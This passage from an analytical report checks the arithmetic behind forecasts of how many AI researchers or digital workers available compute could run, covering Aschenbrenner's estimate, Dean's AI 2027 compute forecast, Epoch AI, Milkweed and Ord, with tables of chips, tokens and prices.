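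Some of any such fall in price comes from cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that excludes this effect for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In that estimate, better algorithms alone cut the price of achieving a fixed GPQA Diamond score 3.2-fold per year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This is almost exactly the half an order of magnitude per year that Aschenbrenner assumed. It also measures progress in running models, the part of his argument that needed support.

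None of this shows that the newest model is cheap. The table applies his formula to list prices for models released between 2020 and 2026, keeping his 30 million chips, half of them for research, and his rent of $1 per hour. The GPT-4.5 price comes from Glenn Lockwood's page *GPT-4.5*, the Claude Opus 4.6 price from the LessWrong post *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, and the Claude Opus 5.5 price from Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. The counts are this report's own calculations.

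| Model | Price per million output tokens | People matched by half the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $60 | 42 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | 42 million |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | $30 | 83 million |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | $150 | 17 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | $25 | 100 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | $20 | 125 million |

On this evidence, he got the price of a token about right. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) supports this with a much larger sample of 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% per year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 40% per year, with a wide margin of error, and all of that decline came from better models going on sale.

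GPT-4.5 is the exception, with an output price ten times that of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model Lockwood compares it with. Lockwood calls it gargantuan and thinks its price probably reflects its size. Prices have stayed flat partly because developers have mostly chosen to sell models they can run cheaply. If the first model that could replace a researcher had to be at least as large as GPT-4.5, the table's fourth row would be the better guide.

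The price per task can also rise while the price per token stays flat. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, reaching a given overall score became much cheaper. But the cost of a fully correct answer to a given question rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score and writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. Zhu likewise finds no established fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. Aschenbrenner's formula would not capture this, because it treats the number of tokens in an hour of work as fixed.

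### Fewer copies, each faster

Aschenbrenner adds that a company could run fewer researchers at a higher speed, for example 1 million of them at about 100 times human speed. He relies on an estimate by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, that an operator can replace k³ parallel copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. Total output then falls by a factor of k. Aschenbrenner assumes that the copies start at five times human speed and sets k at about 5. Each group of 125 copies then becomes one copy that runs 25 times as fast as before, or 125 times as fast as a person.

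His count of 1 million looks too high. If each copy works at five times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies. Dividing that by 125 leaves 160,000 copies, which together do the work of 20 million people (own calculation). He seems to have divided the 100 million by 125 directly, and so counted the fivefold speed twice. A million copies at 100 times human speed would still do the work of 100 million people, so trading copies for speed would not have reduced the total work done.

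He then makes a larger claim, that soon after the first AI researchers arrive, 100 million of them would each be working at 100 times human speed, the equivalent of 10 billion people. He expects the AI researchers to first make themselves 10 or 100 times faster, rather than gain speed by running fewer copies. He cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4, reasoned about as well and ran about ten times as fast.

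Judging roughly from the price evidence, a 100-fold gain takes human researchers a little under two years at Emberson and Roodman's rate of 13-fold per year, or about four years at the 3.2-fold rate for algorithms alone (own calculation). AI researchers in such numbers might well be quicker. But the 10 billion figure is still a forecast about their success, whereas the 100 million is an estimate of what the chips could run on the first day.

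### What 100 tokens a minute leaves out

The human thinking rate is the weakest input. Aschenbrenner calls it a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers to consider their own internal monologue. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, which is about 75 words per minute. Epoch AI uses 380. Davidson's rate of ten tokens per second is six times Aschenbrenner's and would cut the 83 million human-equivalents to 14 million (own calculation).

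All these rates count only the words a person thinks, but an AI agent uses far more tokens to do the same job. Aschenbrenner assumes 6,000 tokens per hour of human work, whereas GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million on METR's software tasks. At those rates, half of his fleet would match between 500,000 and 5 million people (own calculation).

At $30 per million tokens, an hour of human-equivalent work costs $0.18 in Aschenbrenner's estimate. According to *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Anthropic spent about $22 per hour on each AI agent in an experiment where agents did research on AI supervision. That would buy 880,000 tokens if it all went on Claude Opus 4.6's output. Half of Aschenbrenner's fleet rents for $15 million per hour, which would pay for about 680,000 such agents (own calculation). This is a count of running agents, which may each do more or less work in an hour than a researcher.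 If each did 100 hours of human work per hour, together they would equal about 68 million researchers, most of Aschenbrenner's 100 million.

Aschenbrenner anticipated part of the objection. In a footnote, he agrees that future models will use more tokens, but says his calculation already accounts for this because it defines a human-equivalent as 100 tokens per minute. Longer thinking therefore counts as more hours of work. In a table in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he equates using tens of thousands of tokens on a problem with half a working day of thought, and using millions with several months.

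This accounts for models that think for longer because they have taken on bigger problems, but not for a model that needs a million tokens to do what a person does in an hour. Aschenbrenner's table equates a million tokens with a month of work, so his formula counts that hour's task as a month. He was right that models would soon think at much greater length. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on his forecasts, notes that OpenAI released o1 within months of his essay. But in 2024 he had no way to measure how much of a person's work each extra token would do.

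A better defence of the estimate, which *Situational Awareness* itself makes, is that the exact number matters little. It calls the calculation a simple plausibility demonstration. Even 500,000 researchers would be over a thousand times the few hundred it starts from. It also claims that the 100 million would speed up research only tenfold, because experiments would still be short of chips. An error of a factor of 200 in the count would therefore weaken that forecast less than it weakens the count itself.

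## AI 2027: hundreds of thousands of fast copies on 6% of one company's chips

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published in April 2025, sets aside 6% of a company's chips for AI researchers, compared with Aschenbrenner's half. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it automates its own research. Its prediction of hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027 rests on Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, according to AI 2027's *Research* page. Dean's calculation starts with chip factories and ends with tokens per second. He shows enough of his working for a reader to redo most of it, and most of it holds up. The weakest step is his estimate of how much arithmetic the copies would need.

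### From the world's chips to one company's

Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold per year. In his forecast, a chip of a given size gets 1.35 times faster each year, a rate he takes from Epoch AI's historical data, and manufacturers make about 1.65 times as much chip area each year.

In Dean's forecast, the bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. He doesn't expect a shortage of factory space for processors, because he estimates that AI chips took up at most 3% of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. He guesses that suppliers can double their memory and packaging capacity every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He expected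 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, which is close to the figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that about 16 million were running.

For the company's share, Dean starts from OpenAI, which he thinks was using 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, about 5% of the world's stock. He explains the method in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as romeo. If OpenAI spent $6 billion on computing in a year and paid $2.50 per hour for an H100, it rented about 274,000 of them on average. (The forecast itself uses 250,000 as the average for 2024.)

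Dean expects the leading company to use 15% to 20% of the world's stock by the end of 2027, or 15 million to 20 million H100e, drawing about 10 gigawatts of power. In his forecast, the world's stock grows tenfold from 2024 and the leading company's share grows about fourfold. If that share stayed at its 2024 level, the company could run only about a quarter as many AI researchers (own calculation). Dean calls this a relatively uncertain part of the forecast and suggests reading "the leading company" as any of the top one to three.

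### Why only 6%

Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 40% of its chips for training, 33% to serve customers, 20% to generate training data, 4% to run experiments, and 1% to run AI models that helped its own staff. He projects that in the last quarter of 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its chips for experiments and 6% to run AI researchers, while the share for training falls to 20% and the share for serving customers falls to 13%.

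The share for AI researchers stays at 6% all year because, Dean argues, the company has plenty of researchers by this point, and running more would leave them fewer chips to test their ideas on. In his figures, the chips available per researcher for experiments fall sharply between 2024 and 2027. For 2024 he assumes 1,000 employees and 10,000 H100s for experiments, or ten each. In the first quarter of 2027, 14% of the chips run experiments and the AI researchers do as much thinking as about 5 million people, which works out to about a fifth of an H100e for each of those 5 million (own calculation).

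The 6% share is the least certain number in the estimate. Dean describes his forecast of chip production as informed, but calls the section on how the company divides its chips "exploratory and uncertain" and a best guess. A company that used 12% of its chips to run copies would have twice as many.

### The quarterly forecast

Dean takes 6% of the company's average stock in each quarter, rounds the result, and works out what those chips could run. The last two rows of the table are this report's own calculations.

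| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chips (H100e) | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Chips running AI researchers (H100e) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
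| Total tokens per second | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |
| People matched | 5.2 million | 8.7 million | 13.5 million | 19.4 million |

The bottom row depends on how fast a person thinks. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at ten words, or about 13 tokens, per second. *model size scaling in 2023 2031* takes the same figure from one of his charts. That is 600 words per minute, compared with Epoch AI's 380. With Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute, the first quarter's copies would match 41 million people instead of 5.2 million (own calculation).

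Most of the apparent gap between Dean's hundreds of thousands and Aschenbrenner's 100 million arises because Dean gives a smaller share of chips to AI researchers and counts copies rather than the number of people they would match. If Dean's company gave half its chips to AI researchers in the first quarter, those researchers would match 45 million people, even at Dean's own rate for a human (own calculation).

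Dean bases his estimate of the model's size on GPT-4o, which he takes to have 200 billion active parameters. He expects the leading model of early 2027 to use about 1,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and assumes size grows with the square root of compute. That gives 6.3 trillion parameters, which he rounds up to 10 trillion. In the scenario, the size later falls to 2 trillion as AI researchers quickly find ways to get more ability out of smaller models. Dean thinks they may approach a limit, and guesses that the human brain is equivalent to a model of about 1 trillion parameters.

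### Fitting copies onto a chip that doesn't exist

Dean's copies run on a chip that the company designs in-house with help from its own AI. He imagines packages that each have 60 times the silicon area of an H100, 720 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory. Each costs about $600,000, and he budgets 4,000 of them for the first quarter. The total is about $2.4 billion, or $8,000 per copy (own calculation).

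One of these chips can hold the whole 10-trillion-parameter model. To find the largest number of copies that fit alongside it, Dean works through these steps:

- The parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 5 terabytes.
- He reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the copies' KV caches.
- Each copy works with 20,000 tokens of text. For each token, each of the model's 250 layers stores two lists of 50,000 numbers, at half a byte per number.
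- A technique called grouped-query attention, in which parts of the model share these lists, cuts the cache to a tenth. Each copy then needs 25 gigabytes.
- 11 terabytes ÷ 25 gigabytes = 440 copies.
- To give every copy one new token, the chip reads the parameters and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total. At 720 terabytes per second it can do this 45 times a second.

The figure of 440 copies is correct if the calculation includes a tenfold saving, which Dean mentions only in a footnote near the end of the page. The main text lists every other input, so a reader who follows it alone will get 44 copies.

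The chip's memory capacity is less certain. In another footnote, the chip has 360 stacks of memory with 24 gigabytes each. That is 8.6 terabytes, about half the 17.8 in his table, and would fit only 73 copies per chip (own calculation). The mistake does not affect the quarterly forecast, which has far fewer copies on each chip.

The estimate depends more on whether the company will have such a chip at all. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin generation, the standard chips of 2027, to have about 6 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 5.3 times its bandwidth, compared with 100 and 200 times for the in-house chip. With 400,000 H100e of Rubin chips, the company would have less than half the bandwidth it would have with the in-house chips, and could run about 130,000 copies at 230 tokens per second (own calculation).

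### Trading copies for speed

At the other extreme, Dean spreads one loaded model over ten chips and has it serve only ten copies. The chips now read just 5.3 terabytes for each round of tokens, with ten times the bandwidth, so each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second, about 100 times human speed.

Running fewer copies at once lowers total output, because the chips have to read all 5 terabytes of parameters every round, whether for 440 copies or ten. With 440 copies, the chips read about 36 gigabytes per token, 11 of parameters and 25 of cache. With ten copies, they read 525 gigabytes per token, almost all of it parameters (own calculation).

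Dean doesn't say how he arranged the chips for his quarterly figures. But if four chips share each loaded model and serve 300 copies, his method reproduces the first quarter's row exactly. With six chips and 400 copies, it gives 288 tokens per second for the second quarter, close to his 290. The table compares the four-chip arrangement with the two extremes, using the first quarter's 4,000 chips. The totals are this report's own calculations.

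| Arrangement | Copies served by each loaded model | Tokens per second per copy | Total copies | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per model, memory full | 440 | 45 | 1.76 million | 79 million |
| Four chips per model | 300 | 230 | 300,000 | 69 million |
| Ten chips per model, few copies | 10 | 1,350 | 4,000 | 5.4 million |

Moving from the first row to the second makes each copy five times as fast and reduces the company's output by only 13%. Output falls more steeply later, when there are too few copies to share the reading of the parameters.

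This looks a little too optimistic because Dean's method leaves out the time chips spend communicating. By his arithmetic, a company could keep hundreds of copies on each loaded model and make them all as fast as it liked by adding chips. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer, and at 1,350 tokens per second and 250 layers, they have about 3 millionths of a second per layer (own calculation). This is why Dean stops at ten chips instead of spreading one model over a thousand. He assumes that the links between those ten are fast enough, and says he is fairly confident that a fuller treatment wouldn't change his curves much. Epoch AI has since published an index that compares chips on communication as well as memory and arithmetic, but Dean's chip is hypothetical, so no one can measure its links.

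### How much arithmetic the copies need

The arithmetic limit that constrains Dean's 440 copies per chip also affects his quarterly forecast. In the first quarter, his copies need:

300,000 copies × 230 tokens per second × 2 × 10^13 FLOP = 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. If 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed again, 400,000 H100e can do 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The copies would need 86% of that (own calculation), far above Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30% and the 10% Dean himself assumes for the models OpenAI served to customers in 2024.

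The second quarter's copies would need even more, at 97% of the peak. These figures assume 4-bit arithmetic, as Dean's memory calculation does, but his quarterly table labels the models as 8-bit. With 8-bit arithmetic, the first quarter's copies would need 172% of the peak, which is impossible.

A different reading of the model's size partly resolves this problem. Dean gives the size in "dense-equivalent" parameters, meaning that the model takes as much computation to run as an ordinary model of that size. But in a footnote, he equates an ordinary model of 10 trillion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that has 20 trillion but uses only 2.5 trillion for each token, and so needs a quarter of the arithmetic. The table shows the share of the chips' 4-bit peak that the copies would need under each reading (own calculation).

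| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every parameter active | 86% | 97% | 56% | 26% |
| Active parameters a quarter of the dense-equivalent size | 22% | 24% | 14% | 6% |

The second row is plausible, if optimistic for the first half of the year. But a mixture-of-experts model needs 10 terabytes of memory instead of 5, because all 20 trillion parameters have to be loaded. With 300 copies working on different things, the chips also have to read nearly all of those parameters for each round of tokens. If the caches stay the same size, the extra reading slows the first quarter's copies from 230 to about 165 tokens per second (own calculation). Because that loss is modest, the mixture-of-experts interpretation is the best defence of Dean's figures.

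If the model used all 10 trillion parameters for every token, the forecast would be several times too high. At 10% utilisation, the first quarter's chips could then run 35,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, and at 30% they could run about 104,000 (own calculation).

Assuming 20,000 tokens of text per copy has a similar effect. That is about 15,000 words, which seems short for a researcher working through a large codebase. If each copy had 262,000 tokens, as in Li's workload, bandwidth alone would limit the first quarter's chips to about 36,000 copies at the same speed. The chips would then run at only about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed, the level Dean assumed for 2024 (own calculation).

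Dean's estimate of AI use inside OpenAI in 2024 implies far lower efficiency. In it, 1,000 H100s produce 250 billion tokens in a year with a model of 2 trillion parameters, which would use under 2% of the chips' peak 8-bit performance (own calculation). The low figure may be a mistake, because the amount of computing he quotes would be enough for 20 times as many tokens.

Dean may have assumed too large a model. If a model with 300 billion active parameters, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, could do research, the first quarter's chips would have enough arithmetic speed to run more than a million copies at 230 tokens per second, even at 10% utilisation (own calculation). Dean's estimate of 300,000 copies assumes a very large model, which lowers the count, and very efficient chips, which raise it.

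### One million copies or 600,000

The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, on the same 6% of the company's chips. The table gives 600,000 copies at 32 times human speed for the last quarter. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million people for the summary and 19 million for the table, a 2.6-fold difference (own calculation).

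A little of it comes from timing, because the table averages over a quarter in which the company is still adding chips. The rest may come from how Dean shrank the model. The model has a fifth as many parameters in the last quarter as in the first, but the table's speeds for the second half of the year are close to what his method gives if the parameters shrink and the caches stay at 25 gigabytes per copy. By then most of the data the chips read is caches, so having fewer parameters hardly increases the speed.

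A smaller model would normally have smaller caches too. If its width and number of layers shrink in the same proportion, a model with a fifth of the parameters has caches about a third of the size. The last quarter's chips could then run 1 million copies at about 750 tokens per second, or 57 times human speed (own calculation). This is close to the summary's figures, so the summary may be the better reading of Dean's method, even though it looks like a mistake. Running that many copies this fast would need 75% of the chips' 4-bit peak if every parameter is active, or 19% with a mixture of experts.

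### The copies in the story

The main text of *AI 2027* gives another set of counts. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027 and 250,000 in June, when they use 6% of its chips. By September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and the speed reaches 60 times in October. In November it runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5.

All of these copy counts are below Dean's quarterly figures, but where the scenario gives a speed, the copies are also faster than his. Agent-3 runs at 30 times human speed, so 200,000 copies match 6 million people, compared with 5.2 million in Dean's first quarter. Agent-4's copies match 15 million people in September and 18 million in October, compared with his 13.5 million and 19.4 million for those quarters (own calculation). AI 2027 seems to use the same trade-off between number and speed as Dean, but with fewer, faster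 copies. The copy counts differ by up to a factor of two, but the estimates nearly agree once speed is included.

Unlike Dean's forecast, the scenario also converts copies into skilled workers. It equates the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. That is four copies per coder, which lowers the human equivalent from 6 million people to 1.5 million coders. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that each AI coder has the equivalent of roughly eight copies working inside it, some of which may be smaller or specialised models. Eight copies per coder would give 25,000 coders, or 750,000 after adjusting for speed (own calculation). They don't explain why the two ratios differ. Both ratios allow for the possibility that one stream of tokens may not do one person's job, which Karnofsky, Davidson and Aschenbrenner handled by definition.

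Another of Kokotajlo and Lifland's footnotes puts OpenBrain's stock at 100 million H100e in September 2027. Dean's forecast puts the whole world's stock at that level three months later, and OpenBrain's at about 12 million. The footnote is about how efficiently Agent-4 learns, so it doesn't affect the number of copies. But taking 6% of the footnote's figure would give a research budget of 6 million H100e, more than seven times Dean's.

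### What commenters made of the hardware

The most detailed published criticism of the chip forecasts came from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, and mainly concerned when the chips would arrive. He expected Rubin systems to be about twice as fast as the previous Blackwell generation in 16-bit arithmetic, and thought no one would start training models on them before late 2026, and more likely not until 2027. He estimated that the largest model of late 2026 would use at most 10^28 FLOP of training compute, and the largest of late 2027 probably no more than four times that. These numbers are close to the scenario's at some points, but he expected companies to fall behind its forecast for months at a time while they built the next generation of data centres.

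Nesov also pointed to Rubin Ultra, a version due about a year after Rubin with twice as many processors per chip and twice as many chips per rack. A company expecting it would have a reason to hold back on ordinary Rubin chips, so he thought having 4 gigawatts of them so early was a bit sudden.

Dean, posting as romeo, agreed with nearly all of this. He estimated the same twofold gain from Blackwell to Rubin, adjusted for chip size, and expected Rubin to come into use in early 2027. In the scenario, an early version of Agent-2 uses 10^28 FLOP in late 2026, the most that Nesov allowed. Dean said he had written the forecast before Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra. But he added that by 2027 the scenario is no longer an extrapolation of an ordinary market, because OpenBrain urgently wants chips for experiments and specialised chips for running its AI researchers.

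That reply is reasonable within the story, but it makes the hardware depend on the AI's success. The in-house inference chip allows more than twice as many copies as Rubin would, and it arrives in early 2027 because AI helped design it. If the AI turned out less capable, the company would probably have fewer and weaker AI researchers. In the same comments, romeo describes *AI 2027* as a modal forecast, not the team's median, and as a plausible story on the faster side of what the team expected.

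In a Hacker News thread, the user Aurornis complained that the scenario ignored the physical limits on making chips. Dean's forecast begins with those limits, so the complaint is unfair. Another user, joshjob42, pointed to the supplement in reply and checked the number of copies by arithmetic. A 10-trillion-parameter model thinking at ten words per second needs about 300 trillion FLOP per second, so joshjob42 estimated that one of Dean's inference chips could run about 1,000 human-speed copies of it, or 5,000 of the 2-trillion-parameter model. At 5,000 copies per chip, 10,000 chips could run 50 million.

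Dean's summary implies exactly this, but it adds less support than it seems to, because the chips would have to run at about 75% of their 4-bit peak (own calculation).

Joshjob42 found the hardware timeline reasonable but had more doubts about the size of the model. He or she suggested that an AI able to do the work of a Nobel laureate could easily need 10 to 100 times more computing than Dean allows, or perhaps 1,000 times. With 100 times more computing per worker, the first quarter's 5.2 million people would fall to 52,000 (own calculation), which would still be five times the combined staff of the leading AI companies in 2025.

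## Epoch AI, October 2025: digital workers from OpenAI's token output

Dean's estimate used hypothetical chips and a hypothetical model. In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar estimate for an existing company and model, OpenAI and GPT-5. They estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day and divided by the number of tokens equivalent to one digital worker, meaning one person's eight-hour day of work on tasks that AI can already do. Their median was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

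Epoch AI was more interested in economic growth than in AI research. Companies can double their stock of chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could therefore grow many times faster than it does today. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative.

### Nineteen trillion tokens a day

Denain, Ho and Sevilla made two estimates of the token supply, one of them based on OpenAI's chips. Using reporting by The Information, they put OpenAI's total stock at about 1.1 million H100e, with 44% of it, or 480,000, running models. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic on chips that support it, 8-bit on the rest, and 5% to 30% utilisation. That gives around 10^25 FLOP per day, about 12% of the 8-bit peak of 480,000 H100s (own calculation). At 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100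 trillion tokens per day.

The other method starts from ChatGPT's traffic. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which points to about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter as many again for developers who use the models through OpenAI's API:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens per day

Mixing the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. That is 220 million tokens per second, or about 460 per second for each H100e (own calculation).

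The estimate is based on tokens that the chips were already generating for customers, so OpenAI would have had to more or less shut down ChatGPT to run all 7 million digital workers.

As a check, Denain, Ho and Sevilla compared their median with Google's reported 980 trillion tokens per month, around 35 trillion per day. This check is weaker than it looks because, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write. That article assumes eight input tokens for every output token in ordinary use. At that ratio, Google's models were writing fewer than 4 trillion tokens per day (own calculation).

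The figure of 4,000 tokens per message is similarly uncertain. The same article cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where an average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. If ChatGPT's answers also averaged 800 tokens, OpenAI would have been generating only 4 trillion tokens per day, and the median would fall to about 1.5 million workers (own calculation). OpenRouter's customers may be quite unlike ChatGPT's, so this lower figure is not a correction, but it shows how much the estimate depends on a number that outsiders have to guess.

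### How many tokens make a working day

Epoch AI first converts tokens to workers using human thinking speed. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, 19 trillion tokens would match a day's thinking by 80 million people. Denain, Ho and Sevilla don't accept this figure as it stands, because a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI's other conversion uses METR's software tasks. METR records how long people, mostly paid contractors, take to do each task, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's day of such work, so 19 trillion tokens would match between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

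Denain, Ho and Sevilla combine the two conversions because they don't know how many human tokens one GPT-5 token is worth. But their median of 7 million is close to 7.5 million, the midpoint of the METR range on a logarithmic scale. Giving the two conversions equal weight would put the midpoint at about 25 million (own calculation). So the thinking-speed conversion seems to have little effect on the median, though it may help to explain why the upper end of the interval is so high.

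Seven million workers a day implies 340,000 tokens per hour of human work, 11 times the thinking rate (own calculation). The lower bound of 400,000 workers implies far more. Even 10 trillion tokens per day, at 8 million tokens per worker, would give 1.25 million workers, about three times that bound. The count would fall to 400,000 only if GPT-5 needed more tokens than it typically did on METR's tasks, or if OpenAI produced fewer than either method suggests.

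### The brain comparison

Epoch AI also compares its result with the brain method. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP per day would run about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this number as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate.

That is a mistake, because 7 million is only 70 times 100,000, or 60 times the unrounded figure of 116,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million to 58 million. Epoch AI's one-line summary of the post mentions "tens of millions of digital workers", so the 500 may be left over from a draft with a higher median. The post also describes the world's working population as two orders of magnitude larger than 7 million. The world has a few billion workers, so the difference is closer to three orders of magnitude. Two would also fit an estimate in the tens of millions.

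The factor of 60 overstates the gap because the two estimates use different units. The 116,000 brains run day and night, whereas each digital worker works eight hours a day. On the same eight-hour basis, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20 (own calculation).

### What the workers can't do

The count leaves out the tasks GPT-5 couldn't do, so Denain, Ho and Sevilla do not claim that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. They expect the count to become more meaningful as AI becomes able to do more of what people do, at least as a lower bound on the economic effect. Where AI can do a task, it usually costs much less than a person. They put the cost of an hour's debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5.

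Epoch AI notes that 7 million digital workers would probably far outnumber the world's human AI researchers. The figure is 700 times the roughly 10,000 people the leading AI companies employ. Epoch AI adds that using the digital workers mainly for AI research could speed up progress and so increase their number, but it leaves that question for later.

A company would not use its whole inference fleet for research. At Dean's research share of 6%, 66,000 of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100e would run AI researchers. That is enough for about 1 million digital workers at the median and 55,000 at the bottom of the interval (own calculation). Both numbers would still exceed the human staff, but the comparison is only meaningful if the digital workers could do the same job.

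There is little evidence that these digital workers could do an AI researcher's job. METR's tasks include some AI research and engineering, but most of a researcher's work is unlike a benchmark task. METR reports that agents generally do better on benchmark tasks like these than in messier settings. Some agents could solve hard coding problems that take a person an hour, yet made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine. METR's study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI raised their productivity little or not at all, even on short tasks.

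### Half an H100 for an hour of expert work

Casey Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated the same quantity from prices, without guessing the size of the model. In METR's study, about $80 of API spending did the equivalent of 13 hours of human labour, at a cost of roughly $6 per hour of labour. Milkweed took this to be half the hourly cost of renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service. By this estimate, one H100 does the work of two experts, again only on tasks that models can already do.

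Milkweed then applied this to the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI had estimated at about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024. That would match 8 million people, a little under 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. Milkweed's point was that AI was still small, because there were too few chips to replace many people even if a model could do every white-collar job.

The 8 million figure counts workers active at the same moment, while the 1 billion figure counts people who each work only part of the day. Converting the 8 million to full-time employees raises it to 34 million, or 3.4% of the 1 billion (own calculation).

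At Milkweed's rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100e are equivalent to 960,000 people at any moment, or 2.9 million of Epoch AI's eight-hour digital workers (own calculation). That is within the range Epoch AI got from METR's tasks, but less than half of Epoch AI's median. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent, because both measure human work by METR's tasks.

The rental price is the weakest step in Milkweed's calculation. Half an H100-hour for $6 implies a price of $12 per hour, whereas Dean assumed that OpenAI paid $2.50. At Dean's price, $6 rents 2.4 H100-hours, so the world's 4 million chips match 1.7 million people instead of 8 million. But some of the $6 would be profit for the company selling the tokens. With the 50% gross margin that Epoch AI guesses for GPT models, the chips match 3.3 million people (own calculation).

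Another of Milkweed's sources supports a lower count. It describes agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR also uses. In each eight-hour run, the agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. A run cost around $123, compared with $1,855 for a human expert. That is $15 per hour instead of $6, which would cut the 8 million to about 3 million (own calculation). The agents did not necessarily match the experts' results, and storing text they had already read might have made the runs much cheaper.

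Milkweed expected the cost of running models to keep falling at least tenfold per year, so that AI would go from doing 1% of knowledge work in 2025 to 10% in 2026 and all of it in 2027. Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen about that fast. But Milkweed applied that rate to all knowledge work. Most of that work would need newer models, and the price per token of the newest models has stayed roughly flat.

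### Longer tasks take more tokens per hour

Both estimates assume that an AI's cost to do an hour of human work is constant. The philosopher Toby Ord tested this assumption in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart of performance against spending. For each model, he divided the cost of a task by the hours a person needs for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120, about what a software engineer costs, on two-hour tasks. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 per human hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Every model became more expensive per human hour as it neared the longest tasks it could manage.

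If all of GPT-5's cost was for output tokens at Epoch AI's price of $10 per million, it needed 1.3 million tokens per human hour on the 45-minute tasks and 12 million on the two-hour tasks. At 12 million tokens per hour, OpenAI's output would support 200,000 digital workers, half of Epoch AI's lower bound (own calculation). Ord warns that METR's prices for the OpenAI models may have been estimates, and that the true costs could be several times lower. If they are four times lower, the 45-minute tasks need 325,000 tokens per hour, almost exactly the rate implied by the figure of 7 million digital workers, and the two-hour tasks need 3 million. The ninefold rise from the shorter tasks to the longer ones remains as long as the error is the same for both.

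Results from a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, support the same conclusion. OpenAI released it in November 2025, and METR allowed it up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest limit so far, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes. Five million tokens on a task of that length is 1.9 million per human hour (own calculation). This is an upper limit, because an attempt could finish before using all 5 million. METR also cautions against comparing token counts across models, partly because its setup for this one used more tokens per action.

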